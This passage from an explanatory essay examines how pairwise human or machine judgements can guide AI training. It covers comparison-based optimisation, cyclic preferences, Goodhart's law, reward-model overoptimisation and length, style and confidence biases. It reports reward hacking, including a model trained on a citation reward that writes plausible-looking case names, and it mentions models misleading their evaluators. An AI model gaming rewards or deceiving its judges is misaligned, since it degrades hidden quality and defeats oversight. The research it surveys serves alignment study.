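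They left open whether comparisons could also match the faster "accelerated" methods, which set the size of each step by the steepness of the slope. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, showed that they can. Their method does not need to know the steepness, because it searches along a line and then across a plane for the best point. For 1,000 dials and an error of one ten-thousandth of the problem's natural scale, the older methods need on the order of 10 million or 1 million comparisons, and the new one needs on the order of 100,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a wide range of accuracies, knowing the exact quality of every output would hardly speed up the search. Richtárik and Mahran also show that majority votes preserve this speed, apart from logarithmic factors, when each verdict has a fixed chance above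 50% of being right, whatever the earlier verdicts were.

These proofs require that the judge's accuracy not fall as the outputs improve, but the judge doesn't need to know what the best possible output is.

### Noisy and conflicting verdicts

*Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simpler method of trying a random change and keeping it if the judge approves. On a smooth slope, a small enough random change is about as likely to help as to hurt, so accuracy slightly above 50% is enough. Near a peak, most changes hurt, which limits how close the method can get to it with steps of a given size.

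The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over guessing. A judge who is right 51% of the time therefore needs 100 times as many comparisons as one who is right 60% of the time. If accuracy also falls as the outputs become more alike, halving the slope at which the search stops takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many when accuracy is constant.

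Judges who want different things cause a more basic problem. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) illustrates it with pairs of simple functions. The same problem can arise with changes to a treatment plan. One change might help one patient by 3 units and harm another by 1, for an average gain of 1. Another might help the first by 1 and harm the second by 3, for an average loss of 1. If both patients always vote for what suits them, each change gets one vote for and one against, so no number of these votes will show whether a change helps or harms on average.

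Inconsistent judges can do better than consistent ones here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a patient with 3 units at stake votes for the better option 95% of the time, and a patient with 1 unit at stake does so 73% of the time. If half the patients gain from a change and half lose, the change wins about 61% of votes when those who gain have 3 units at stake and those who lose have 1, and about 39% when the stakes are reversed. The errors therefore provide information about how strongly each patient is affected, but only if all patients are equally likely to err for a given difference in quality.

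Chen and colleagues also say that progress under this kind of noise eventually stops, when no small change wins much more than half of its comparisons. The output may be excellent by then, or the judges may be unable to perceive the remaining differences, and the votes look the same in both cases.

Nobody trains a language model by testing its parameters one at a time. The model Motwani and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, so using this method to find a single direction that improves quality would take billions of verdicts. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues show that if only a small number of independent directions affect quality, the number of verdicts needed can depend on that number instead of the parameter count. In practice, developers usually rely on a reward model to get more use out of a limited number of verdicts. The theorems show that comparisons contain enough information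 to guide optimisation, but not that people could supply enough of them without a reward model.

### A backflip from 900 verdicts

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the first well-known demonstration that a small number of comparisons could be enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person would find this hard to demonstrate because they would have to control the joints of an unfamiliar body.

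The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call a tie or decline to compare. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, used the reward model to train the policy, and showed the person new clips of the improved movements. To avoid wasting questions, they trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

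After about 900 verdicts, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The judge, one of the researchers, had spent less than an hour on those verdicts. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, with extra credit for height, power from the joints and backward movement, but had no term for the landing. The robot trained with it did flip, though OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant". That opinion comes from people presenting the other method and concerns only one behaviour. Still, it shows how someone can recognise a good backflip without being able to put everything that makes it good into a formula.

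To measure the method more objectively, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human verdicts worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 verdicts, the policy learned a good deal in most of them, but it did not get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a policy trained on the real score with the same algorithm, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score rewarded only overtaking it.

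OpenAI reports that some of the policies reached superhuman performance, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* also mentions superhuman results. OpenAI doesn't say which human players it means, so "superhuman" may not mean better than the best experts. But the judges, who were not experts, only had to recognise good play in clips lasting a second or two, not play as well as the policies they trained. Good play in these games and a backflip are both easy to recognise, so the experiment supports the step-by-step argument only for tasks where judges can still see progress.

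The experiment also showed why judges need to keep comparing new clips as the policy improves. When the researchers collected all the verdicts at the start, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips, in which the policy played badly, gave the reward model little information about how good play differs from merely safe play.

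### When preferences go round in a circle

Even a judge who applies the same rule consistently can send the policy in circles. Here are three treatment plans with marks for three aspects, where higher is better:

| Plan | Effectiveness | Safety | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the judge prefers whichever plan is better on more criteria. A beats B on effectiveness and convenience, B beats C on effectiveness and safety, and C beats A on safety and convenience. A policy that always moves to the preferred plan will go from A to C to B and back to A.

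Following the judge's preferences can even lead to a worse plan. Suppose A, at (3, 1, 2), is replaced by a slightly worse version of C, at (0.9, 1.9, 2.9), which still beats A on safety and convenience. That plan is then replaced by a slightly worse version of B, at (1.8, 2.8, 0.8), which is replaced in turn by a slightly worse version of A, at (2.7, 0.7, 1.7). The judge preferred each plan to the one before, but the last plan is worse than the first in every aspect.

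Christiano suggested a way to define the goal of training when preferences form a cycle. Two players each submit an output, the judge picks one, and the winner takes a point from the loser, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. A player who always submits the same plan will lose to an opponent who submits the plan that beats it. The *minimax* solution is the strategy with the best result against the strongest possible opponent. For the three plans above, it chooses each with probability one third, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one output beats all the others, the solution always chooses that output, so the game also covers the ordinary case. Christiano thought this was the only solution that could make sense for cyclic preferences, and that it would be good enough for most purposes.

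An ordinary reward model gives a different answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a separate score for each output, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their average win rate against the outputs in the data. In elections, this is the Borda count. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair:

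| Plan | Average win rate | Probability in the minimax solution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 14% |
| B | 35% | 29% |
| C | 55% | 57% |

A policy trained hard against the reward model would always produce A, which loses to C 70% of the time. The minimax solution is a mixture of the three plans that consists mostly of C, because C loses to only one plan, and only narrowly. This mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against any one of the plans.

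Social choice theorists, who study how to combine the preferences of many people, call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it for training language models. When opinion is divided among a few answers, the model would vary which one it gives.

The minimax solution for millions of possible outputs is too large to calculate directly, but a policy can approach it by playing against itself. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents *self-play preference optimisation*, in which each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the policy's other outputs. Motwani and colleagues later used the same kind of reward for stories. Because both players in the game have the same options and payoffs, Swamy and colleagues could prove that one policy playing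 against itself is enough.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, using cyclic preferences over its final position. Each position lost to positions a little further round a circle, and between two positions in the same direction from the centre, the one further out won. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving round the circle. Their guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, so the last policy may end anywhere on the circle.

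In other tests, Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the verdicts at random. Their method still learned well with 30% reversed, and on average it tolerated about 10 percentage points more noise than a method that used a reward model. Programmed rules made the comparisons in these experiments, so the errors were random, as the third premise requires.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the game to language models. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trains a policy that does as well as possible against any rival policy. As in ordinary training from feedback, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, no other method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a substantially better worst case for people's average welfare.

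A small change in who does the judging can greatly change a maximal lottery. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish-speaking users differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1 80% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. If 51% of users are English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% are, it picks model 1 about half the time and model 3 nearly all the rest.

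Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the lottery with the best result in whichever group of users it serves worst. On votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the ordinary lottery always picked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs divided the probability among four models and did better in the language group it served worst. Both methods can find only what the judges prefer, so if every judge overlooks the same danger in a treatment plan, the winning plans can still contain it.

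### When the better path looks worse

The fourth premise can fail even with a perfect judge and no cycles. Suppose a plan prescribes 50 mg of one drug, and a better plan would prescribe 5 mg of another. Changing only the drug gives the patient ten times the right dose, and changing only the dose makes the treatment too weak. If the policy makes one change at a time, the judge will correctly reject both and never see the better plan.

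The mathematical results have the same limitation. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, no efficient method is known or expected for finding the highest point of a landscape with many peaks. Researchers therefore aim for a point where the ground is level. This is enough for some problems, but in general a level point may be a minor peak.

One remedy is to let the policy make several changes before the judge assesses the result. Sernau's work on the Riemann proof is an example, since someone who judged only by length might have rejected the expanded version that he later condensed. A language model writes whole plans, so it can also change the drug and the dose together. But a plan with 100 details allows 100 single changes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and most of them will be useless. A judge has to be more accurate when improvements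 are rare, as calculated earlier. Larger changes can also be harder to assess, as with AlphaGo's move 37, which proved useful only about a hundred moves later.

### Differences too small to notice

If improvements are too small to see, the judge can compare versions that are further apart. A hundred improvements of 0.01 add up to a gap of 1.0, and with that gap the better version wins 73% of the time. About 18 judgements are then enough to tell the result from chance, compared with 154,000 for a single improvement.

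This only helps if something else keeps the policy improving between checks. A reward model can do that by learning from pairs whose differences people can see, then scoring differences too small for them to notice. Its scores are useful only if the features that distinguished the visible pairs still matter for smaller differences and better outputs, and hard training makes that assumption less likely to hold.

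### Slow drift

A small, consistent bias in a judge can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two plans is better, but picks the more confident one 51% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, this moves the policy about 20 steps towards confidence, which is less than the 30 or so steps that luck would typically produce. In 100,000 comparisons, the bias adds up to 2,000 steps and luck to only about 300. A consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so over a long training run it outweighs random errors, which largely cancel out.

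Comparing the latest output with a much earlier one catches some kinds of drift. In the cycle above, the judge would immediately prefer the original plan A to its spoiled copy. But the check fails if the judge is biased in favour of what has changed. A judge who slightly prefers confident plans will prefer the final, extremely confident plan to the first one, probably by a much wider margin.

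## Visible qualities that stand in for hidden ones

A judge may prefer confident treatment plans because confidence is easier to see than effectiveness. But visible signs can be useful. Someone who cannot check a medical argument can still compare how clearly two arguments cite their sources, looking at whether each claim names a study and whether a reader could find the supporting passage. A writer who did the research can usually provide such citations more easily than one who guessed, so the better-sourced argument is more likely to be right.

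Clear sourcing is a *correlated quality* here, a visible feature that tends to accompany the quality the judge cares about but cannot observe. A directional aspect such as clarity may be worth having for its own sake. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the judge would still want the feature after learning the hidden quality. A patient who knew that two plans would work equally well would still want the clearer one, but would have little reason to prefer the one with more footnotes. Many features fit both descriptions. Good sourcing, for example, also lets a reader check the argument later.

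*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy.

### How much a weak sign is worth

Suppose the visible and the hidden quality both follow a normal curve across outputs, with correlation r. If a judge picks whichever of two random outputs has more of the visible quality, that output also has more of the hidden one with probability

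1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. This is a coin toss at r = 0 and certainty at r = 1.

Selecting the output with the most visible quality from a larger group yields more hidden quality on average, even if the correlation r between the two stays the same. When both are measured in standard deviations from the mean, an output's hidden quality equals r times its visible quality, plus a remainder unrelated to visible quality. The top output out of 100 typically has a visible quality about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Since the remainder averages zero, its hidden quality averages about 2.5r standard deviations above the mean.

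| Correlation r | Pairs in the right order | Hidden gain, best of 100 | Hidden gain, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.01 | 3.08 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 2.51 | 3.85 |

If the visible quality has a correlation of 0.2 with the hidden one, a judge who relies on it picks the better output of a pair only slightly more often than chance. Yet the output that ranks highest on the visible quality among 100 is typically better than 69% of all outputs, or 89% if the correlation is 0.5. In this model, choosing from more candidates always helps, although going from 100 to 10,000 increases the gain by only about half.

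### Four ways the link can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as a warning that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The recruits will be better than average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best, because selecting for height also selects for everything else that makes people tall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the loss exactly for a score that equals real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of any gain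 in the score that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If real quality and the error in the score have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. The result is disappointing but never harmful, because real quality keeps rising with the score. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this effect is hardly what Goodhart's original law was about.

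*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches outputs unlike those in which people observed the link between the visible quality and the hidden one. Among ordinary answers, the longer one may nearly always be better, so a reward model learns that longer is better at any length. Gao and colleagues saw policies trained this way write very long answers when a short one would have served the user better.

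In *causal* failure, someone changes the sign without changing what it used to indicate. Raising a pupil's grades doesn't teach the pupil anything. Likewise, adding citations to a finished medical argument makes it look better researched but no more likely to be right.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own aims. In a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the bounty. A model that has learned to mislead its evaluators would be another example.

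Noise can do more damage than in the regressional case if it doesn't follow a normal curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, the score and real quality can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A simple example shows a similar effect. Suppose sourcing and medical quality have a correlation of 0.5, except that one plan in 1,000 has a padded reference list that makes it look better sourced than any plan without padding. The padded plans are of average medical quality.

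| Plans to choose from | Chance that a padded plan wins | Average hidden gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Only one random pair in 500 contains a padded plan, so the judge would still be right about 67% of the time on random pairs. A visible sign of quality can therefore pass ordinary accuracy tests but fail under heavy selection.

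### Attributes left out of the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identify conditions under which a stand-in not only may fail but must. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an optimiser works towards a target that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

1. More of any attribute makes the person better off.
2. Every attribute uses up limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.
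3. The target rises with each attribute it mentions, stays fixed, and the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go.
4. A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or makes the person worse off overall.
5. At least one attribute missing from the target can fall very low.

Under these conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough. This happens because the optimiser can beat even the highest target score possible among the states the person would find acceptable. It does so by reducing the missing attribute a little further and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the target includes. The loss doesn't lower the target score, so the target's maximum lies outside the acceptable states.

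Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. If its target includes only revenue and engagement, optimizing for that target first raises the total to 20, with all four at 5. This early improvement would make the target seem like a good one. Further optimization lowers the total to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

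The theorem doesn't predict how soon the hidden qualities will get worse, and its second assumption doesn't always hold. If a plan's sourcing can improve without taking anything away from its medical content, the content doesn't have to get worse. But answers usually have limited space and readers have limited attention, so better sourcing can leave less of both for the medical content.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) created such a conflict with legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length. Each response was limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) and was supposed to end with a yes or no answer. After training, the average response contained 0.61 citations instead of 0.06 and 193 words instead of 107. Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses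 with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The reward encouraged more words than the limit allowed, which often left no room for the final answer. The experiment shows that when space is limited, training on some attributes can displace one that the reward leaves out. It doesn't show that the model became worse at law, because a higher limit might have saved many of the answers.

In a separate test, Sahoo and Shenk extracted case names from the trained model's responses, and all of them looked structurally plausible. Someone who compared the sourcing without looking up the cases would have noticed nothing wrong.

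Overall pairwise judgements omit fewer attributes from the target than this reward did, but they still omit any that no judge can perceive.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers need to know the real quality of the outputs at every stage to see how far training can safely go. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the work of Ouyang and colleagues and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the gold one.

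They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, has the policy write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases, they measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of this divergence, the following curves fitted the gold score R:

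Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit from optimising, and β determines how quickly the benefit runs out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks when choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If β is twice as large, the gain peaks when choosing the best of 12, and is half as large. The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so the decline can't be detected from that score.

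Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

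They attributed the shortfall present from the start mainly to regressional failure, and the later decline mainly to extremal failure, which occurs when the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

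Using a gold model also hides a second problem. The judge's preferences are a proxy for hidden quality, and the reward model is a proxy for the judge. The experiment measures only the error in the second proxy. If human judges prefer answers that merely look right, a reward model that copies them perfectly will still reward the policy for producing such answers.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

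The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many normally distributed outputs, as in the best-of-100 calculation above. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the largest possible gain is roughly

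σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the outputs. The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Too little optimisation wastes the data, and too much goes beyond what the data can support, so K should grow in step with log M.

Under this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, and slightly less closely when noise had changed a third of the verdicts. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues chose among answers that a fixed policy had already generated, and they leave tests with human verdicts and real policy training to future work.

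### Length, style and confidence

Researchers have measured length more than any other stand-in. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers mostly preferred the weaker output once it became the longer one. The size of the length gap seems to matter less than which output is longer. In the original comparisons, lawyers picked the better output 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and 66% in the quarter with the largest.

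Machine judges differ in how much they favour long answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared their preference for length with people's. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the human preference by 11.3 percentage points and LLaMA-3.3-70B by 9.9, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about 2 points below it.

How informative an answer seems can also stand in for its quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested machine judges on answers to questions about images. The judges picked the better answer more than 65% of the time on a set where the more informative answer was worse in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy dropped almost to chance. Always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the judges may have relied on little besides informativeness.

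Formatting can reveal which answer in a pair is preferred even when length doesn't. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length was a trivial shortcut for identifying the preferred answer in training pairs written by Qwen and Gemma models. In one set from the Olmo 2 family, the preferred answer was longer only 55% of the time, but features such as bold type still offered a shortcut.

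Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive wording also sways judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a similar bias towards "concreteness", meaning specific details, figures and technical terms. This bias is especially awkward for medical advice, where an exact dose is helpful if it is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

Such signs can still be useful. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had machine judges compare models' answers on five benchmarks with known solutions. The resulting rankings closely matched rankings by true accuracy, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of models were in the right order. Correcting for style hardly changed this agreement.

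In about 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges could only go by other features. Rankings based on these comparisons alone still had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy, which means they put 84% of model pairs in the right order. More accurate models evidently write answers that look better. But in the same comparisons, adding repetitive text to an answer cut its chance of winning from 81% to 29%. When only one answer was right, repetition made no difference. Appearance seems to matter most when the judge can't see a difference in correctness, as will often happen with superhuman outputs.

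### What a correction leaves behind

Public leaderboards try to remove the effect of length statistically. AlpacaEval has a machine judge compare models with a fixed baseline. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlpacaEval's length correction, a regression that predicts each verdict from the model's ability, the difference in length between the answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. In the regression, the effect of length levels off as the difference grows. The leaderboard then calculates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. LMArena has used a similar correction that also adjusts for headings, lists and bold text.

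For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in latent quality. If the regression attributes 0.30 of the gap to length, 0.11 remains, and the corrected win rate is 53%.

The regression cannot separate judges' preference for length from their preference for the content that the extra words added. If longer answers cover more exceptions, the correction takes away credit that the model deserved. The regression also needs enough pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. The legal study had almost no such pairs until the researchers wrote new outputs.

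Correcting a training reward, unlike correcting a leaderboard, changes what the policy learns. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the policy may then shift to another stand-in. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, against a standard reward model, with and without a length penalty. At the highest penalty, responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models treat a lack of hedging as confidence. Shorter responses also leave less room to work out an answer, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

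Visible features are often linked. Among about 14,000 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing length could therefore encourage flattery, although flattery didn't measurably increase in the training experiment.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, which can't show whether the bias has shifted to another stand-in. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that moves the bias elsewhere, and one that lowers real quality can all give identical results on the fixed set, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. The difference appears only in what the policy writes after training. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift. In five cases, real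 quality fell in at least one setting.

### More signs, fresh verdicts or less optimisation

A judge who uses several correlated qualities can cancel out some of the noise in each. If k visible qualities each have a correlation of r with the hidden one, and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of

√(k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²))

The average of four signs that each correlate with the hidden quality at r = 0.5 correlates with it at r = 0.76. Ranking by this average orders 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for a single sign. Choosing the best of 100 outputs by the average raises the hidden quality by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 for a single sign.

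But the errors are rarely independent. A persuasive writer with a weak argument will improve its clarity, its confidence and its list of references all at once. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, four signs combined reach a correlation of only 0.59 with the hidden quality, and no number of such signs can exceed 0.63. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of combining several reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining them reduced over-optimisation, but one of the papers they list concludes that doing so does not eliminate the problem. The most useful sign to add is therefore one whose errors have different causes. For example, a judge learns more from looking up a few of the cited studies than from another measure of how professional the references look.

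Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy improves deals with a different part of the problem. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same, the final score is higher by

βd log k

Each round starts a new curve near its origin, before the decline begins. Under the formula, k rounds that each stop at their peak would gain k times as much as one round. The formula must fail once the rounds become very short, and adding rounds does not remove the initial shortfall that α reflects.

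Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about their model. Each short period of optimisation makes the person better off if they regularly update the target to include the attributes that currently matter most and the optimiser wastes no resources. Rubric Curriculum RL changes its criteria during training for much the same reason. But the person must know which attributes currently matter most, including any that have been getting worse unseen.

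New verdicts also correct only the reward model's errors in predicting the judge. If the judge treats long reference lists as a sign of quality, a second round of comparisons will favor them again, and the reward model will learn that preference more accurately. Someone has to check whether the visible sign still accompanies the hidden quality, using at least some cases where that quality is known.

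Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, a suitable target can no longer mislead it, but they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. In practice, developers penalise the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It prevented some of the decline but didn't improve the score at any given KL distance. They suspected that other training settings might change this.

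A strict limit conflicts with reaching superhuman quality. If visible and hidden quality have a correlation of 0.5, an output must be 6 standard deviations above average in visible quality for its expected hidden quality to be 3 above average. If visible quality is normally distributed, only about one output in a billion is that good. To find one, a developer would have to search far beyond any range in which people had checked the correlation, or move there in several rounds and check it again in each.

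Finding the right place to stop optimizing requires a separate measure of quality, as does finding the turning point in Rubric Curriculum RL. Gao and colleagues had the gold model for this, but a developer training a policy to write medical arguments has only a judge who cannot assess the medicine and so compares the sourcing instead.

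## Whether a judge can recognise work they could not produce

A judge who could assess the medicine in a treatment plan would not need to compare its sources. Whether comparisons can guide training above human level therefore depends on how often people can directly assess work they could not have done themselves. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have long argued about this under the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation".

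### Why judging should be easier

Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave a detailed defence of the slogan while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. Christiano has taken a similar position in online debates. Their case, put together from both, runs as follows:

1. In many unrelated fields, people judge work with far less effort and skill than it takes to produce.
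2. This has a general cause. A producer has to search a huge number of possibilities, while a judge only has to examine the ones on offer.
3. A judge can reject anything they are unable to assess and ask for another attempt.
4. A person can therefore get better results by judging an AI system's work than by doing the work alone.

Most spectators can tell who is winning a football match, though very few could play in it. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers spend much less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. Go is harder to judge, since even professionals could not tell who was ahead halfway through the game in which AlphaGo played move 37.

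Leike's figures for academic research come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had two committees review some of the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers they both reviewed. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both committees reject most papers. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement would mean that each committee rejected about 46% of the papers the other accepted. The reviews clearly contain a signal, but it is weaker than the 77% suggests, and agreement doesn't show that the committees were right.

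Leike also lists exceptions to the principle that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the result as a dog. Buyers of food supplements can't measure what is in the pills without a laboratory, and many of the products on sale are poor. Leike wants the principle to hold long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research better than people can, and he doesn't need it to hold at every level of ability, because those systems would then help with the rest.

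### Faults that buyers do not notice

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that the slogan is wrong about most of the world. His case has four steps:

1. To judge something well, people need to know which questions to ask and what to look at.
2. In most fields, knowing this is a large part of expertise, so people who could not do the work often cannot judge it either.
3. Producers improve what their customers notice and have little reason to improve anything else.
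4. Work that satisfies a non-expert will therefore usually have serious faults that the non-expert has missed.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he applies this to his own house. He expects that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He has not tested this prediction, and he says that doing so would be costly. One reader replied that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly find clever features they would never have thought of.

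Even if Wentworth is right about his refrigerator, it is still much better than one he could have built. His examples show that buyers can end up with something far worse than they would want if they knew more, but judging could still be easier than producing. But the qualities a judge overlooks matter in training, because they can get worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

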